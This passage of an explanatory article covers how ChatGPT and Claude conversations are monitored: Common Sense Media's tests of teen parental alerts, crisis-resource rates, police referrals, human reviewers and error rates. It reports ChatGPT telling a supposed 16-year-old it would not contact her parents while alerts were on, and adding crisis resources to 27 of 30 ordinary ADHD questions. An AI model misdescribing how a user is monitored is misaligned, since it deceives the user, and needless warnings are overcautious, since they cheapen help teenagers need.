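The testers concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. They may be right, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The new ones were free, while the account used before the launch and the one that produced the later alerts were paid. An account with 541 crisis prompts also gives a monitor many more chances to raise a flag than an hour of conversation does. Testers could check whether history matters by sending the same conversation from new and old accounts on the same plan, all linked for at least a day.

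The assessment has other limits. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, the testers didn't try voice conversations, and Common Sense Media didn't measure how well its reviewers agreed with each other. Still, the result for accounts that had been linked long enough is worrying. Engadget reported that in an earlier test, in November 2025, alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours and sometimes didn't come at all.

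An alert to a parent is only one possible response to a crisis, so the testers also examined what ChatGPT told the supposed teenager. They compared its replies to 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource:

| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a medical resource | 77% | 74% |
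| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused the drops. The clinical reviewers often thought the content of the replies was sound, and in some areas better than before.

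ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the launch. Before it, virtually all of its replies to these prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment, compared with only 13% afterwards. The answers would help both the model and any human reviewer judge how urgent the situation was.

At the other extreme, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none of the questions called for them. Teenagers who get a helpline number every time they mention trouble concentrating may no longer read the message when they need it.

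In one test, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact her parents, even though her account was linked to theirs and alerts were on. This case and the report that ChatGPT claimed to have made for Brooks both show that users can't rely on the chatbot to describe how their chats are monitored. A teenager who believed ChatGPT might reveal something she wanted to keep from her parents, and would have good reason to feel deceived if they then got an alert.

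Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version. It also reported that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. The testers acknowledge that ChatGPT has far more users, but the comparison shows that a much faster response is technically possible.

### When companies call the police

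In September 2026 the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The suit says OpenAI had identified the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that OpenAI's safety team had flagged the 18-year-old attacker's conversations about gun violence but decided they did not meet its threshold for alerting the police.

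The monitor seems to have worked in this case, since it flagged the account to people who could act. The dispute is about their decision not to call the police, which is easy to criticise in hindsight. A fair judgement would also require knowing how many other people had similar conversations and never hurt anyone, and what the police could have done with the information.

Future attackers are much rarer than people in a suicidal crisis, so false alarms are a much bigger problem when monitoring for attackers. If one in ten million weekly users were planning an attack, that would be 120 people. A monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in ten thousand of the other users would flag 108 attackers and about 120,000 innocent people. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms, but they would have to be extraordinarily accurate to avoid sending the police to many innocent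 people.

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It applies this standard flexibly, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, the method and the time in a chat. A flexible standard may catch people whom a checklist would miss, but it also leaves users less able to tell what will lead to a report.

Anthropic contacted the police about a woman in Florida, whose case became public in early October 2026. On 26 September she told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's system flagged the conversation, and the company's reviewers decided to report it. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge.

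A Florida woman charged after a conversation with Claude told investigators that she had been using it as a kind of diary, and she reportedly denied intending an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. A court has yet to decide whether she is guilty. The Florida law covers threats made in a way that allows another person to view them. A threat in a chat might qualify, in part because the company's reviewers can read it, while one in a paper diary kept in a locked drawer probably wouldn't.

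Even if she meant none of it, the decision to report her is easier to defend than the decision to charge her. Reviewers saw an explicit threat against a named target and an apparent reference to a weapon, and unlike the police, they couldn't visit her to find out more. Whether prosecutors should treat words typed to a chatbot as a crime is a separate question, and a company can't control what they decide once it has made the report.

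Other reports to law enforcement have had different outcomes. In August 2026 Anthropic told the San Francisco police about a user who had threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought a rifle, but the police made no arrest. OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Florida who had written in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

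These cases don't show how often companies make the right decision, because a referral that leads to nothing rarely becomes news. Anthropic's published figures don't show this either. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but, as Tom's Hardware noted, it doesn't count the cases Anthropic referred on its own initiative. Companies could publish how many referrals they make and how many lead to an arrest, a welfare check or no action, without identifying anyone.

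### Who reads the conversations

Many people write to chatbots about things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some of them probably assume that nobody else will read it. If a service uses human reviewers, that assumption may be wrong. Only software processes most users' messages, but people can't tell in advance whether a reviewer will read theirs, and the conversations that reviewers read are likely to be the most private.

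People also read what users write for reasons other than safety. According to Business Today, reports in September 2026 revealed that contractors who review the image editor in Microsoft's Copilot can see users' prompts, uploaded photos and edited results. Some assignments included sexual, disturbing or potentially illegal material. The contractors' job was to judge whether the edits were accurate, not to flag dangerous content.

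A reviewer has a strong reason to open a conversation when someone may be about to die. The reason is much weaker when a contractor looks at a family photo to check an edit, because the company could ask for permission or pay people to supply test photos. When companies call both "human review", users can't easily tell what they have agreed to.

OpenAI says that its safety reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These are sensible protections, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

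OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether this trade-off is necessary. Sometimes it isn't. An alert that tells a parent to check on their child, without a transcript, gives up fairly little privacy for a possibly large benefit. But no design removes the conflict entirely, since a parent who learns that their daughter has mentioned self-harm may be learning something she wanted to hide.

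Some teenagers have good reason to hide it. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have made her situation worse. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who supports the alerts about eating disorders, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments involves the family, but acknowledged that some parents don't help or may contribute to the problem. It would help teenagers like this to choose their contact, as adults already can, but OpenAI offers them only a linked parent or guardian.

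Monitoring may also discourage people from asking for help. A teenager who expects an alert could unlink her account, although OpenAI then tells the parent. She could also open another account or switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. An adult who has read about the Florida arrest might stop writing about violent thoughts that he doesn't intend to act on and wants to be rid of. That may be an improvement if he talks to a therapist instead, but probably not if he talks to nobody.

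It is unclear how many people would react in these ways. Suppose alerts help 1,000 teenagers but lead 5,000 others to stop mentioning self-harm to a chatbot that would have referred them to a helpline. The alerts could do more harm than good, even if every one was correct. Golin wants OpenAI to test such features on a smaller group first and measure both whether the flags are accurate and whether teenagers end up better off.

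### Notice, appeals and error rates

Clear notice would address part of the privacy complaint. Before they write something sensitive, people should be able to find out that software checks their messages, that a person may read them, and what could lead to a call to a parent or the police. Telling people when they are flagged is even more useful, and OpenAI already does this for adults who have chosen a trusted contact. But it isn't always wise, because a warning that the police are coming could help someone who is about to attack another person.

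Users can appeal some decisions. OpenAI says it reviews appeals against bans and other enforcement, and one of its help pages gives separate instructions for account closures and temporary suspensions. An appeal can restore a novelist's account after a mistaken ban, but it can't undo a police visit or an alert that has reached a parent, so those responses need good review beforehand.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media has asked whether the public can trust the classifiers that decide what reviewers see. Golin wants to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each one. If reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each chat, "human review" would mean much less than it seems to.

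Companies could easily publish the share of flags that reviewers reject, because reviewers already make that decision. The number of people a monitor misses is much harder to find, because nobody has looked at their conversations. The usual method would be to have someone read what a random sample of unflagged users wrote.

With the error rates assumed earlier, about 15 in every 100,000 unflagged users would be at risk. Reviewers would have to read the private conversations of 100,000 people to find those 15. A company could ask for volunteers, but people who agree to let strangers read their chats may differ from those who don't. It could also have a language model search the sample first, but the count would omit any at-risk users whom that model also missed.
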